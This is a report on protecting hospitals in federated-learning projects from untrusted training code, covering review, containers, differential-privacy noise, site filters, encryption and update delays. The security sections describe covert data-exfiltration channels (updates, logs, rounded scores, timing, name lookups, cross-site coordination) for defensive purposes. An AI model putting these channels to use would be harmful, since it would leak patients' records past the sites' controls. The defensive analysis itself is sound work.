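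*FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much code such a project can involve. Its system, built on FLARE, uses AI agents to prepare a federation for training. An agent at each site writes an adapter, a program that converts the site's records into a common format, and an agent at the server writes the shared training code. The researchers tested the system on four tasks, using 39 collections of eye images that each stood in for a hospital. All four training jobs completed their 100 rounds. A hospital that took part in all four tasks would have to approve at least eight AI-written programs: four adapters and four training programs.

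FedReady's agents cannot approve their own code. The system runs a set of checks and accepts a program only if its hash matches the version that passed. For training code, the checks include a trial run on artificial data. Xu and colleagues say that this process controls who accepts the code but doesn't establish that the code is correct. They assume that the agents make honest mistakes, and they don't try to defend against a malicious operator of the system.

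Their record of 19 failures during development supports testing before review. Four of the failures came from the software environment, and all four appeared only when the code ran. In another, the system had accidentally dropped some required fields from the artificial test data. The agent rewrote the training code seven times without success because the fault was in the test data. If all eight sites in that task had reviewed each attempt, they would have done 56 reviews of code that could not have worked. A federation should therefore ask its reviewers to read only code that has passed its tests.

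AI can also help with the reading, for instance by explaining to an administrator what each part of a training program does. But an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Xu and colleagues found a similar risk in their own system, where agents also wrote some of the checks on tables of patient data. Those checks could repeat an adapter's mistaken assumption, so a program could pass them and still misread the records.

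The AI service can also give data a new way out of the hospital. In FedReady, an outside company ran the model that wrote the adapters, and that company could receive excerpts from records the agent read. This can happen even if the finished adapter is harmless and every hash matches. No private data leaked because the images were public, but Xu and colleagues say a real site would have to authorise the provider's access or run the model on its own premises.

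The simulation had no human approval step. For real use, Xu and colleagues call for an operator to approve generated code before it is deployed, and for signed programs whose build others can reproduce. All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which has an interest in making federations quicker to set up, yet they still call for human approval. They did not measure how long the approvals would take.

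## What limits the harm from code that has been admitted?

Suppose the malicious fifth line has passed review at all six hospitals and now runs in every round of the lung-scan project. How much data it can take depends on where each hospital runs the code and how it processes the results before sending them out. An administrator can control both without understanding the code.

### Trial runs on artificial data

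Bottomly and colleagues ask, at a minimum, for evidence that the developer has tested the model and its training code on public or simulated data. They also suggest attacking the training process in FLARE's simulator.

A hospital can learn what the code normally needs by first running it on artificial scans. If a round takes six minutes, 8 GB of disk space and a connection to one address, the hospital can make those the limits for the real run. The trial itself closes none of the channels, since the code may behave differently with real scans.

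### Containers and read-only data

FLARE can start a job as an ordinary process on the site's machine, where the code can probably read any file that FLARE's account can read. Version 2.8.0 also lets a site run each job in a Docker container or a Kubernetes pod, two common kinds of isolated environment. According to NVIDIA, a job run this way can access only the datasets configured for its study. The fifth line could still read the lung scans, but not the records for a separate breast-cancer project.

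The release notes mention neither read-only data nor blocked connections, so the administrator should set up both. Training code needs to read the scans but not change them. Read-only access prevents the code from deleting records or corrupting them for later studies, but it doesn't prevent copying. The code also needs a folder for temporary files, which the hospital should empty after each job. Otherwise, one job could leave stolen records there for a later job with better network access to send out.

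Isolation of this kind adds little to running time. *GUPT* (Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that runs untrusted analysis programs on confidential data, each in its own sandbox. Over 6,000 runs of a clustering program, the sandbox added 1.26 per cent to the running time. But a container shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that core could let the code escape. A separate virtual machine is a stronger barrier.

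### Blocked connections

GUPT gives the untrusted program no network access, so the program cannot send data out directly. The program instead hands its result to a trusted program on the same machine, which passes it on.

A FLARE job is harder to cut off from the network because, as NVIDIA explains, FLARE's log streamer runs inside the job's own process and sends new log lines to the server from there. Even if the hospital blocks every other address, the fifth line of code could try to send scans to the server, where an accomplice might collect them. Limiting the data sent per round makes this slower and easier to notice. The hospital should also block name lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

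### Logs, scores and running time

Small outputs need limits too. *Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for running untrusted code on large datasets. In its example, an online shop hires an analyst to count its orders. The analyst's program reports a million orders if a certain customer is in the data and none otherwise, so the total reveals whether the customer is there. The system requires the analyst to declare a range in advance, such as 0 to 25 orders per customer, and replaces any value outside that range with one inside it. It also never releases labels chosen by the untrusted code, because a label can contain anything.

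A hospital could apply the same idea to training by releasing one overlap score per round, between 0 and 1 and rounded to two decimals. There are 101 possible scores, so each can carry about 6.7 bits. Over 1,000 rounds, the scores could carry about 830 bytes, enough for eight patient records of 100 characters. Unrounded 32-bit scores could carry 40 records over the same number of rounds.

A free-text log has no such limit, so the hospital should keep it on site or have someone read it before releasing it. FLARE's `allow_log_streaming` setting turns off NVIDIA's own log streamer, but custom code might send the same text by another route, so a site that accepts such code shouldn't rely on the setting alone.

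Airavat doesn't tell the analyst that a value was out of range, because the warning could reveal something about the data. A developer investigating why the code misreads scans at one hospital would find that hard to accept.

Code can also leak data through its running time. Malicious code could finish a round quickly if a certain patient is in the data and slowly if not, which reveals one bit per round to anyone who can time it. GUPT gives every program the same fixed time. If a program finishes early, GUPT waits, and if it runs over, GUPT stops it and returns a constant value. If a federation did this, every round would take as long as the slowest permitted case.

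### Noise in the developer's own code

That leaves the parameter update, the largest channel. Differential privacy is the best-founded way to limit what the update reveals. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one patient's records, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, including a patient's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.65, plus a small allowance $\delta$. An observer therefore learns almost the same thing whether or not the patient took part.

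The usual method, DP-SGD, adds the noise during training. In *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, each site applies it before sending its update. This protects patients from a curious server operator if the training code is not malicious. The guide's list of threats includes intruders, curious coordinators and participants who send harmful updates, but not a dishonest developer.

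Adding noise in the developer's code doesn't protect anyone from that developer, who can leave the noise out, reduce it, or write the scans into the update after adding it. Apheris says that creators of custom models on its platform can choose any privacy technology or none, and that it runs the result as it is. To protect against the developer, the site has to add noise itself to whatever the code outputs.

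### How much noise the site needs

The site first limits the length of the update $u$, treated as one long vector, to a chosen value $C$. This step is called clipping:

$$\bar{u} = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

The site then adds random noise from a normal distribution to every coordinate. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that one patient's records can change the clipped update. Ordinary training code averages over many scans, so one patient usually changes the result only slightly, but untrusted code could return a vector of length $C$ if a certain patient is present and its negative if not. The two are $2C$ apart, so the site has to assume $\Delta = 2C$.

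For $\varepsilon$ below 1, a standard formula gives a sufficient standard deviation for the noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{2C \times 4.84}{0.5} \approx 19.4\,C$$

per coordinate. The whole update is no longer than $C$, yet every one of its numbers receives noise of about $19.4C$. In a network with 25.6 million parameters, the noise vector would be about $19.4C \times \sqrt{25.6 \times 10^6}$ long, or some 98,000 times the length of the update. Training can tolerate noise larger than the signal, because errors partly cancel over many rounds, but not on this scale. Averaging over six hospitals would reduce the noise only by a factor of about 2.4.

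The calculation also covers only one round. Airavat and GUPT treat privacy as a budget from which every released result subtracts its epsilon. By simple addition, 1,000 rounds at 0.5 each give a total epsilon of 500. More exact accounting lowers the total to about 21, but $e^{21}$ is over a billion, so the formal guarantee would still be very weak. To keep the total at 0.5 for the whole project, the hospital would need to add roughly 30 times as much noise in each round.

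### Running the code on separate blocks

The site can reduce the sensitivity without trusting the code. It divides its patients into $k$ blocks, runs the code on each block separately, clips each result to length $C$ and averages them. Each patient is in only one block, so they can change the average by at most $2C/k$, and the noise falls to $19.4C/k$. The site has to keep all of a patient's scans in the same block and prevent the runs from communicating.

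For a hospital with 300 patients, this gives:

| Blocks | Patients per block | Noise per coordinate | Noise length, 10 numbers | Noise length, 5,000 parameters | Noise length, 25.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 19.4C | 61C | 1,370C | 98,000C |
| 10 | 30 | 1.94C | 6.1C | 137C | 9,800C |
| 100 | 3 | 0.19C | 0.6C | 14C | 980C |
| 300 | 1 | 0.06C | 0.2C | 4.6C | 330C |

Dividing the patients into blocks makes a short list of results usable, but not a large network. It also reduces accuracy, because each run has fewer patients to learn from. A model trained on three patients will probably be poor even before the site adds any noise.

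GUPT uses this method. Mohan and colleagues tested it on 26,733 chemical compounds, each described by 10 numbers, with an unmodified program that predicted which compounds cause cancer. The program was right 94 per cent of the time when it ran directly on all the data, but only 75 to 80 per cent of the time under GUPT. When the researchers ran it without noise on a single block of GUPT's default size, about 450 compounds, it was right 82 per cent of the time, so most of the loss came from the small blocks. The tests used epsilons of about 2 to 10, which give a much weaker guarantee than 0.5. A hospital that wanted 0.5 would have to accept more noise.

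Airavat avoids small blocks by dividing the program instead of the data. The analyst writes only the code that processes a single record, and that code may not carry anything over from one record to the next. Airavat's own trusted code sums the results and adds the noise. Roy and colleagues note that noisy sums are enough for several standard methods, including clustering and simple linear classifiers. On Amazon's cloud, Airavat's running times were within 32 per cent of those of an ordinary system without these protections.

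A federation could try the same division for neural networks. The developer's code would calculate how one patient's scans should change the model, and the hospital's code would clip that change, add it to the others and apply the noise. One patient could then move the average by at most $2C/300$, as in the last row of the table, without the code having to train a whole model on one patient. But the developer would have to give up control of the training loop. For the large network, the noise would still be 330 times the maximum length of the update, so this approach needs far more patients or far fewer trainable parameters.

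### Newer methods for untrusted code

*Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) describes "privacy wrappers", which protect data from programs that the data's holder cannot inspect. A wrapper runs the program on a dataset and on versions of it with some people removed, then releases an answer with a privacy guarantee that holds whatever the program does. The developer can scramble the code to hide it from competitors. This would suit a hospital that cannot review a developer's secret method, but the wrapper returns only a single number and may need an enormous number of runs.

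Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, show how a site can trade runs against data. For a hospital with 300 patients, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, their formulas give roughly the following, leaving out a factor that depends on the range of possible answers:

| Method | Runs of the program | Patients in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | 24 | 12 |
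| Every pair out of 25 blocks | 300 | 24 |
| Every version with 23 patients removed | About $10^{34}$ | 277 |

Using pairs doubles the data in each run, which is practical for a quick program. The method that wastes the least data is impossible at this size. Steinke and Steinke also prove that any protection that works for arbitrary code requires a lot of data or a lot of runs. A site can avoid this only by knowing more about the code, for instance by supplying the training loop itself.

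### The accuracy cost on medical data

There is little evidence from hospital data. Bottomly and colleagues cite a 2019 study of intensive-care records whose researchers struggled to get good performance with differential privacy, whether they used the same settings everywhere or chose them for each site. They also mention newer work in genomics, but give no accuracy figures. The researchers in the 2019 study controlled their own training code, so a hospital that distrusts the code should expect a larger loss of performance.

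Bottomly and colleagues recommend finding the settings in a smaller study on similar public data, such as the cancer data in the US Genomic Data Commons, and choosing the lowest epsilon that still gives a useful model. If no setting is acceptable, the developer should reconsider the model or whether it needs the sensitive data at all. This is sensible, but a small public dataset may misjudge how much the noise would degrade the model for a hospital with unusual patients. Noise hides rare cases most effectively, and the hospitals may have joined the project because of those cases.

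### FLARE's site filters

A site can use FLARE's filters, programs that check or change data on its way in or out, to apply its own limits. NVIDIA's *Data Privacy Protection* lists four points in a round at which they run:

1. At the server, before it sends a task.
2. At the site, before the training code receives the task.
3. At the site, before the result leaves.
4. At the server, before it uses the result.

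In earlier versions of FLARE, only the researcher could choose the filters. NVIDIA concedes that protecting a site's data may not be in the researcher's interest, and now lets the Org Admin set filters that apply to every job in a file called `privacy.json`. A new installation contains only a sample of this file. If the site doesn't create its own, FLARE applies no site privacy filters.

The file sorts jobs into scopes, each with its own filters. A project might begin with public data and light protection in a "public" scope, then move to the hospitals' own data and stricter filters in a "private" one. FLARE rejects a job if the site doesn't recognise its scope, but the developer sets the scope in the job and could label it "public" to get the weaker filters. The site therefore has to make sure that public jobs cannot read private scans.

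In NVIDIA's sample, the private scope uses the SVTPrivacy filter, which adds noise and sends only a tenth of the parameters. Sending fewer parameters would by itself reduce the space for hidden scans from about 260 uncompressed slices to 26. The sample also sets epsilon to 0.2, but this setting doesn't guarantee protection against malicious code. The hospital should ask what sensitivity the filter assumes, and whether it accounts for code that makes the whole update depend on one patient.

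The site's filters run before the job's own. This order is better for incoming tasks, because the site can reject a suspicious model before any of the developer's filters handle it. For outgoing results, it means that the developer's filter handles the update last. If the site's filter has added noise for differential privacy and the developer's filter can use only the noisy numbers, the privacy guarantee holds, because no calculation on a differentially private result can weaken it without going back to the data. But a custom filter that can still read the scans could write them into the update after the site's filter has finished.

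Malicious code might also interfere with the site's filter directly if both run in the same process. A site that accepts custom code would be safer running its final check in a separate program between the job and the network, as in GUPT. The developer's code could not then change the update after the site had approved it.

### Secure aggregation

Sites that use secure aggregation hide their updates from the server by adding secret random numbers that cancel out in the sum. If Hospital A has the value 2.4 and Hospital B has 1.6, they can agree on the secret number 5.3. A sends 2.4 + 5.3 = 7.7 and B sends 1.6 − 5.3 = −3.7. The server can calculate the correct sum, 4.0, but cannot tell what either hospital contributed.

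Secure aggregation helps against a developer who runs the server, but nobody inspects the hidden updates. GovTech Singapore warns that it prevents neither harmful updates nor leaks from the finished model. Malicious code could also coordinate across sites, because it runs at all of them. With six hospitals, five copies of the code could return zero in certain positions while the sixth writes its hospital's stolen data there. The sum would then contain that data intact, and the code could send another hospital's data in the next round. This is reasoning rather than an experimental result, but it shows why averaging offers less protection when one developer controls the code at every site.

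Noise and masking work well together if each hospital adds its own noise before masking its update. The stolen data then reaches the sum with that noise still on it, and the noise from the other hospitals makes it even harder to read.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets FLARE's server average updates without reading them, and only the sites hold the key. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* reports a 2021 benchmark in which simulated sites trained a model for 100 rounds to outline the spleen on CT scans. Without encryption, each message was 19 MB.

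| What the sites encrypted | Message size | Extra time, 2 sites | Extra time, 4 sites | Extra time, 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 283 MB | 20.1% | 15.7% | 20.1% |
| Convolutional layers only | 272 MB | 19.2% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| Three layers | 43 MB | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Encryption had little effect on model quality. The overlap scores were 0.946 to 0.963 with full encryption and 0.943 to 0.956 without it.

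The server and the sites all ran on the same machine, so the 20 per cent leaves out most of the delay a real network would add. Messages also grew about 15-fold, which would turn the lung-scan model's 102 MB update into about 1.5 GB. At 100 megabits per second, uploading it would take two minutes instead of eight seconds. Over 1,000 rounds, each hospital would spend about 34 hours uploading instead of a little over two.

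Encrypting only three layers avoids most of this overhead, but it protects poorly against a malicious developer, whose code could hide the scans in the other layers. It makes more sense when the code is benign and the sites know which layers reveal the most.

More recently, in *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE*, Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) use GPUs to speed up encryption for the decision-tree method XGBoost. FLARE's first version of federated XGBoost assumed that the participants trusted one another with intermediate statistics.

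If the developer's institution also trains as a site, it holds the same key as the other hospitals. If it also runs the server, it can decrypt their individual updates. A federation that relies on this encryption should therefore not let anyone who holds the key control the server.

Encryption also stops protecting the shared model once the sites decrypt it, so everyone who receives the model can access anything it has memorised. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* recommends testing for this before release, for example by checking whether an attacker could tell that a given record was in the training set. It also recommends checking whether reported figures expose very small groups. As with canaries, passing these checks is little evidence that a developer has not deliberately hidden data.

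## How long does a code update take to reach every site?

A corrected file can reach six hospitals within minutes if all of them accept custom code. If each hospital has to review or install it, the update isn't complete until the slowest one finishes, which may take weeks. Hospital federations have published almost no figures on these waits, so project planners have to estimate them.

### What a code update can change

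The wait depends partly on what the developer wants to change, because some changes are sent with the job and others require an administrator at every site to act.

| What changes | Why it may be urgent | Who has to act at a FLARE site |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | The step size is too large and the model is getting worse | Usually nobody |
| Starting weights | The weights contain a backdoor or another hospital's patient data | Nobody, because the server sends them |
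| The training script | It misreads some scans, or a hospital has changed its data format | Nobody with BYOC on, the site administrator with BYOC off |
| A library | It has a security hole, or the new script needs a newer version | The site administrator |
| The federated platform | It has a security hole | The site administrator and often the Project Admin |

A faulty training script can do harm without crashing. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that has linked a site in the UK with one in Thailand. In one of its applications, faulty code once fed chest X-rays to the model sideways. Every performance figure fell, but there was no error message. A fault can also make a model less fair. In the lung-scan project, the fault affects only patients whose hospital has a particular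 make of scanner, and a good average score could hide the harm to them.

A working script can fail when a hospital changes its data. If an export program switches from millimetres to centimetres, the same code will produce lesion sizes that are wrong by a factor of ten.

A new training script cannot close a security hole in a library. In August 2026, an advisory warned of such a hole in the federated client of MONAI, a medical imaging library that works with FLARE, Flower and several other frameworks. Garcia-Dias and colleagues explain that the client loads whatever components its configuration names, so an intruder who controls the central server could run code at the sites. Each site's administrator has to deal with such a hole, however quickly the developer responds.

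Upgrading the platform can require further changes. NVIDIA dropped support for Python 3.9 in FLARE 2.8.0 and removed an old interface that some administrators' own programs may have used. A hospital still on Python 3.9 would have to install a newer version, check that its libraries work with it, upgrade FLARE and perhaps edit its allow-list.

Some platforms may never get a fix. Garcia-Dias and colleagues judged that four of the eight federated-learning engines they looked at were no longer viable open-source projects. One of them is OpenFL, whose developers plan to archive it and send users to Flower. The software from the 71-site brain-tumour study contains a modified copy of OpenFL, and nobody has changed its front end since October 2023.

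Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the data, models and software in a federation change independently. A correction that works with one hospital's libraries may therefore fail with another's.

### One correction under five arrangements

Suppose the developer of the lung-scan model finishes the four-line correction on a Monday morning and wants all six hospitals to run it before training continues.

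| Arrangement | Who has to act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BYOC on | The developer | A mistake in the correction reaches all six hospitals at once |
| BYOC off, manual installation | The developer and six administrators | One administrator is away, or installs the wrong file |
| Approval by hash at each site | The developer and six reviewers | One reviewer asks for a change, so the others have to approve the file again |
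| Signature from a shared reviewer | The developer and the reviewer | The reviewer is away, and all six hospitals wait |
| Sealed TEE image | The developer, whoever approves the code, the image builder, the operator of the key service and six administrators | A hospital starts the old image, which still contains the fault |

With BYOC on, the developer stops the running job and submits a new one with the corrected file. FLIP works similarly. According to London AI Centre's *Federated Learning Nodes*, researchers upload the script that trains the model at the sites, but they cannot change what the server does in jobs that use FLARE. Each site decides in a committee meeting whether to join a project, and the researcher uploads the training code afterwards, so a corrected script doesn't seem to need another meeting. FLIP scans uploaded files for vulnerabilities, but the committee approves the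 project without seeing the code.

Even an instant correction doesn't repair the training rounds already completed. If the fault was there from the start, the developer must either continue from damaged weights or restart training.

With BYOC off, the developer needs help from six administrators. Bujotzek and colleagues needed similar help with urgent fixes to their platform, which didn't always fit the normal release schedule. They rolled out these fixes in joint sessions with the hospitals' IT staff. Such sessions require someone at the hospital with the time and skills. *A Federated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Optimizing Pancreatic Cancer Treatment* (2026) describes the lack of dedicated technical contacts at the sites as a significant challenge, because many problems appeared only when the software was first used.

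Approval by hash ensures that every site runs the same file, but even a small change voids earlier approvals. If five hospitals have approved the correction and the sixth asks for a clearer variable name, the file gets a new hash and the five have to approve it again. Distributing a complete package has the same drawback. Health-RI's *Process for federated processing with PLUGIN* describes a system, built on vantage6, in which every site downloads the same program image for each task. Nobody can install the wrong file by hand, but a site that lists permitted images by hash still has to approve each new one.

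A shared reviewer replaces six approvals with one if all six hospitals already trust that person. A hospital that doesn't must do its own review, and the others must wait for it or continue without it.

The sealed image takes the most steps to update, because every correction requires a new image at each hospital. The old image may still be on the hospitals' disks. It would presumably still start unless the operator of the key service withdrew its key, since the start-up check doesn't cover the training code.

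### The arithmetic of waiting for everyone

The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has published real approval rates. Suppose each of 10 sites has a 90 per cent chance of approving a correction within a week, and that no site's decision affects another's. The chance that all 10 approve within the week is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

or 35 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all 10 are on time, each site would need to be about 99 per cent reliable.

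The average wait can be worked out in a similar way. Suppose approval times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 7 days. Most approvals then come early and a few come very late, and a site that has already taken a week is no closer to approving than it was on the first day. With 10 sites still to approve, the first approval takes 7/10 of a day on average. The next takes another 7/9 of a day, and so on until one site is left, which takes another 7 days. The total is

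$$7\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 20.5 \text{ days}$$

The same two calculations for other numbers of sites give:

| Sites | Chance that all approve within a week, at 90% each | Average wait for the slowest, at a mean of 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7 days |
| 6 | 53% | 17 days |
| 10 | 35% | 20.5 days |
| 38, the number of German university hospitals | 2% | 30 days |
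| 71, as in the brain-tumour study | 0.06% | 34 days |

The two columns describe different federations. If approval times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 7 days, each site has a 63 per cent chance of approving within a week, and the chance that all 10 do so is about 1 per cent.

As sites are added, the chance that all of them approve on time falls quickly, but the average wait for all of them grows much more slowly. Most of that wait is for the last few sites. In the example with 10 sites, the first eight have approved after 10 days on average, so leaving out the last two would halve the delay.

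Twenty days could be longer than the training itself. In FLIP's test, a normal round took about 12 minutes, or 116 rounds a day. At that pace, a 1,000-round project would finish in less than nine days. The test trained only the last layer of a model on about 1,900 X-rays per site, and a lung-scan model would probably take longer. Even so, the developer could not let the faulty code run until everyone had approved the correction, because the training might finish first.

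Real sites are not fully independent. If they all close for the same holiday, they will be late together, so for the same individual rates, the chance that all are on time is higher than the table suggests. Committees can add further delay. If a correction had to go before 10 committees that each met every 30 days on unrelated dates, the last meeting would come after about 27 days on average, even if every committee approved the correction at its first meeting.

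Requests for changes also lengthen the wait. If each of 10 reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of asking for a change, all 10 will approve a given version only 35 per cent of the time. The developer would need to submit nearly three versions on average to get one that all 10 approve.

### Continuing without the late sites

Instead of waiting, a federation can train without the sites that have not yet approved the update, but this changes whose data shapes the model. Suppose 10 hospitals have 100 scans each, and 150 of the 1,000 scans come from the scanner whose images the faulty code misreads. If 120 of those are at two late hospitals, training without them cuts that scanner's share of the data from 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. The updated code would read that scanner's images correctly, but the model would train on only 30 of them.

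A small hospital with one overworked administrator will probably be late more often than a university hospital with its own AI team. It may also have more to lose, since Bujotzek and colleagues found that the sites whose own models performed poorly gained most from training together. The remaining sites won't necessarily get a worse model without the late ones, because the same experiments showed that adding sites can lower performance if their data is too different.

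The federation could instead let the late sites keep running the old code. Suppose five of six hospitals run the corrected code and return 2.4 for a parameter, while the sixth still has the fault and returns 1.6. With equal weights, the average is 2.27 rather than 2.4, so the error is smaller than before but recurs every round.

Some changes are much more dangerous when sites run a mix of old and new code. If the old script scales pixel brightness to between 0 and 1 and the new one scales it to between −1 and 1, both versions return the same number of parameters, so the server can average them without an error. But the averaged parameters then have to suit both ranges of input, and the shared model may work badly with both.

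Mixed versions also make faults hard to trace. If accuracy falls after an update, the cause could be the new script, the old script or the use of both together. If two versions each of the script, a library and the platform are in use, a site could be running any of eight combinations. Ellrott and colleagues recommend recording the code and dataset versions with every trained model, so that a developer can at least see which combination was running. Bujotzek and colleagues say that real federations cannot avoid the difficulty of keeping platform versions compatible. Mismatched graphics drivers were one cause of their failed experiments.

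Stopping all training until every site is ready avoids these problems, but it leaves the machines idle. The longer a federation waits for one hospital to approve the code, the more likely it is that another hospital's ethics approval will expire. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, warn of an ethics approval expiring during a study. If the site keeps training and nobody notices, the whole study may break the rules.

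### Delays in real federations

None of the hospital networks discussed here has published how long it takes to get a finished correction running at every site. Most of the available figures are about starting a federation.

The most detailed timings come from *A comparison of synthetic data generation and federated analysis*, which covers a statistical study of cardiovascular health in Canada and Austria. The COVID-19 pandemic probably slowed that work. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, gives a general estimate of how long ethics reviews and data-use agreements take, rather than a measurement from one network.

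| Source | What took the time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| *A comparison of synthetic data generation and federated analysis* | Planning and coordination | 1.5 years |
| | Setting up the servers | 10 hours in Canada, 8 in Austria |
| | Programming the analysis and learning the software | 3 weeks |
| *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* | Ethics reviews and data-use agreements | Often 6 to 12 months |
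| Peltonen and Chomutare | Configuring firewalls | Weeks |
| | Agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct | Months |
| Garcia-Dias and colleagues | Importing nearly 2,000 X-ray studies at each site | About 6 minutes |
| | Training for 50 rounds | 11.2 hours |

In these projects, reaching agreement took far longer than installation or training. The same is probably true of code updates wherever each version needs approval, though a four-line correction should take much less time to approve than a new collaboration.

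Hospitals may be able to do most of the slow work only once. *Lessons Learned in Federated Cancer Research Pilots* (Nalawade, Wen and colleagues) describes projects led from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston on a commercial platform. One-time security and privacy reviews at each site allowed "rapid iteration" on new research with the same partners. The paper gives no times, and it is unclear whether anyone at the sites looked at later versions of the code.

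FLIP's developers also distinguish the large effort of connecting a site from the small effort of each later project. Their test only partly supports this, because it had two sites and used artificial X-rays, which required no formal ethics review. It also ran on an older release of FLIP, in which a central authority could approve a project for a site. The current release requires permission from each site.

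In the test, the first round took about 64 minutes, compared with 12 for a normal one, mainly because of preparation at the UK site that later rounds didn't need. A developer who stops a job to correct the code may have to repeat that preparation, but an extra hour matters little next to a week of waiting for approval. In the later rounds, the Thai site took 738 seconds and the UK site 130, so the UK machine was idle for more than four-fifths of the time. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* mentions a study of melanoma images in which experiments took several days, partly because the sites' machines were so unequal.

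The larger hospital networks, including the German one, report problems but give no durations. Pati and colleagues mention that resolving sites' questions in the brain-tumour study took many emails and conference calls. NCI tested its network's connections with three more cancer centres in 2025 and is funding work at four centres in 2026, but it gives no approval or installation times. NCI (2026) announced a talk for 16 September on lessons about deployment timelines and failure modes, but the announcement contains no figures.

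This gap exists partly because real deployments are rare, but researchers also tend to leave out practical measurements. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, another review, recommends that they report at least the total running time, the number of participating sites and how they handled drop-outs. These details would not necessarily show how long sites took to approve a correction.

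## What rules can protect the sites and keep updates timely?

A new step size needs less review than a program that reads genomic records. If a federation decides in advance how much review each kind of change needs, its reviewers can concentrate on the dangerous ones and let the rest through quickly. Bottomly and colleagues published a scheme that matches review to risk, but it rates whole projects, not later changes to their code.

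### The OHSU risk matrix

A hospital's AI governance committee and its chief information security officer first rate the data and the model separately, using these criteria:

| What they rate | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Identifiable health records, genomic data, rare conditions, data under special legal rules | Aggregated or synthetic data, logs, data with only general research protections |
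| Complexity of the model | Large language models, image generators, large image-analysis networks | Linear models, decision trees |
| Use of the model | Diagnosis, patient care, decisions in real time | Administration, research, quality improvement |

The two ratings then determine how much review the project gets:

| Data risk | Model risk | What the governance review covers | What the security review requires |
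|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, memorisation, resistance to attack | Highly trusted Project Admin and Org Admins, minimum access rights, and encrypted updates, differential privacy or both |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Highly trusted Project Admin and Org Admins, minimum access rights |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, resistance to attack | Minimum access rights, extra scrutiny of Leads and Org Admins |
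| Low | Low | Expedited review | Minimum access rights |

A project with two high ratings needs the full set of documents. Earlier publications, notebooks (files that combine code with its results) and model cards (summaries of a model's purpose and limits) show whether the model suits its task. Other notebooks record the tests run before training. A role qualification document and FLARE's `authorization.json` show who may do what. `privacy.json` and the configuration files for the server and the sites show how the project protects parameter updates. If the project uses differential privacy, the reviewers also need the data supporting the choice of epsilon.

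The paper gives two examples. In the first, several medical centres train an XGBoost model on de-identified clinical records, purely for research. Both ratings are low, so an expedited review and ordinary access rules are enough. If the centres add genomic data, the data rating may rise to high, depending on institutional and national policy. They then need both reviews, with evidence that the model doesn't memorise records and can withstand attacks. In the second, the centres train a large language model on health records, including genomic data, to support clinical decisions. Both ratings are high, so they need every document, as well as extra protection such as encryption and differential privacy.

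The criteria leave the risk of some projects unclear. The lung-scan model counts as high risk because it is a large image-analysis network, but as low risk because the hospitals use it only for research. The paper has no rule for combining the two ratings. Logs count as low-risk data, although a log contains whatever the code writes into it. A project with two high ratings can also meet the security requirement with encryption alone, but Bottomly and colleagues acknowledge that encryption doesn't protect records the finished model has memorised.

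The matrix has no entry for custom code (BYOC). The paper describes the conflict between the developer and the sites but doesn't resolve it. Reviewers will see the `byoc` right in `authorization.json`, but the paper doesn't explain when to grant it. It describes assessments before and after training but none for code that changes in between, even though a single new file could switch a project with a low rating for its decision trees to training a language model. Bottomly and colleagues offer the matrix as an illustration, not a validated test, so a federation that adopts it has to write its own rule for custom code.

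### Four policies on custom code

A federation can ban custom code, accept it from named people, accept it after review, or agree in advance which changes may go through quickly.

A ban suits projects that use standard components, as in the XGBoost case. Sites know every program that can run, and a small hospital doesn't have to judge a stranger's code at short notice. The developer gains a predictable environment. But a ban doesn't remove the need for new code. The developer of the lung-scan model would still need six administrators to install the correction, and an administrator who installs a file without reading it is no better protected than under BYOC. This may be especially hard for a small hospital with only one administrator to do the work.

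The quickest arrangement is for sites to accept code from named people, which FLARE supports directly. The site knows whom to hold responsible, and a small hospital can check a person's employer and references far more easily than it can review a training routine. However, because the site approves the person rather than the code, this rule doesn't stop honest mistakes or someone who has stolen the developer's credentials. The federation could require a second named person, preferably from a different organisation, to sign each version.

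A review lets the site decide on a specific version of the code, and the developer can later prove what the site approved. But both have to wait for the review, and a reviewer can still miss a well-hidden leak. Hospitals without reviewers have to rely on someone else. Bottomly and colleagues suggest that in a consortium, the site with the most mature AI governance could lead a central evaluation. That would help small hospitals, but the most experienced site may well be the one that developed the model. In that case, the others should insist on a reviewer from elsewhere.

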